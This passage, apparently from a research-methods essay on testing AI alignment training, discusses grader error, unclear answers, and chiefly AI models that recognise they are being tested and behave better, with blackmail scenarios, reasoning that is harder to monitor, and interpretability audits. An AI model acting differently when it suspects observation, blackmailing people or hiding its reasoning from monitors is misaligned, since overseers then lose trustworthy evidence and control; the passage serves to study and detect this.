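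To make this correction, people have to check some of the grader's decisions, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they examine 200 acceptable replies and the grader flagged four of them, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With a reported violation rate of 3%, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.7%. When violations are this rare, it's usually better for people to read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the grader missed.

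A grader's error rates may also differ between the models being compared. It may be more lenient towards replies that discuss the model's ethical obligations at length, and training on ethical reasons produces such replies. People should therefore check samples from both models without knowing which model wrote which reply. It also helps to use a grader from a different family than the model that wrote the training data, because related models may overlook the same faults. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results are more convincing because their evaluations used various grading methods, including criteria written by doctors.

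Unclear answers are another source of error. Slocum and colleagues used Claude to judge whether each answer agreed with the false fact or the true one, and discarded the unclear ones. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 agree with the false fact, 10 with the true one, and 50 are unclear. Discarding the unclear answers gives an 80% rate of agreement with the false fact, while counting all 100 gives 40%. In tests of principles, evasive answers may be what the tester needs to find, so they should have their own category.

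### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic found no misalignment when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), this was because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the same model's low blackmail rate to training on artificial honeypots. Both explanations may be right, because training on thousands of artificial scenarios could also teach a model to recognise such scenarios.

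Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the honeypots, so the models couldn't have read about them. They could still have treated the scenarios as artificial. Doing so can also make a model behave worse, if it takes a dramatic situation as the start of a story and continues with what an AI would do in fiction.

Tests based on real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues drew 16 of their 53 evaluations from real conversations. The model trained on the traits did better than the comparison model on 14 of the 16, so test recognition is unlikely to explain all of its improvement. But its average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 percentage points, while the overall average of 9.1 implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test recognition might explain some of that difference, although real conversations may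 also have left less room for improvement.

Real conversations contain few opportunities for blackmail, so artificial scenarios remain necessary. In January 2026, Anthropic released version 2.0 of Petri, its automated auditing tool, which added 70 scenarios and improved the measures for making scenarios realistic. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

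Another option is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

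A tester should also measure how often the comparison model recognises tests, because training can change that rate. Suppose that two models never misbehave when they recognise a test and misbehave 20% of the time when they don't. If the comparison model recognises 30% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. If the trained model recognises 60%, its measured rate is 0.4 × 20%, or 8%. The training would appear to have prevented more than 40% of the misbehaviour, although the two models would behave identically whenever they didn't recognise a test.

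The tester can detect this by writing each scenario in two versions, one realistic and one with obvious signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient piece of blackmail material. If the trained model's advantage is large in the obvious version and disappears in the realistic one, the training has probably taught it to behave well during tests.
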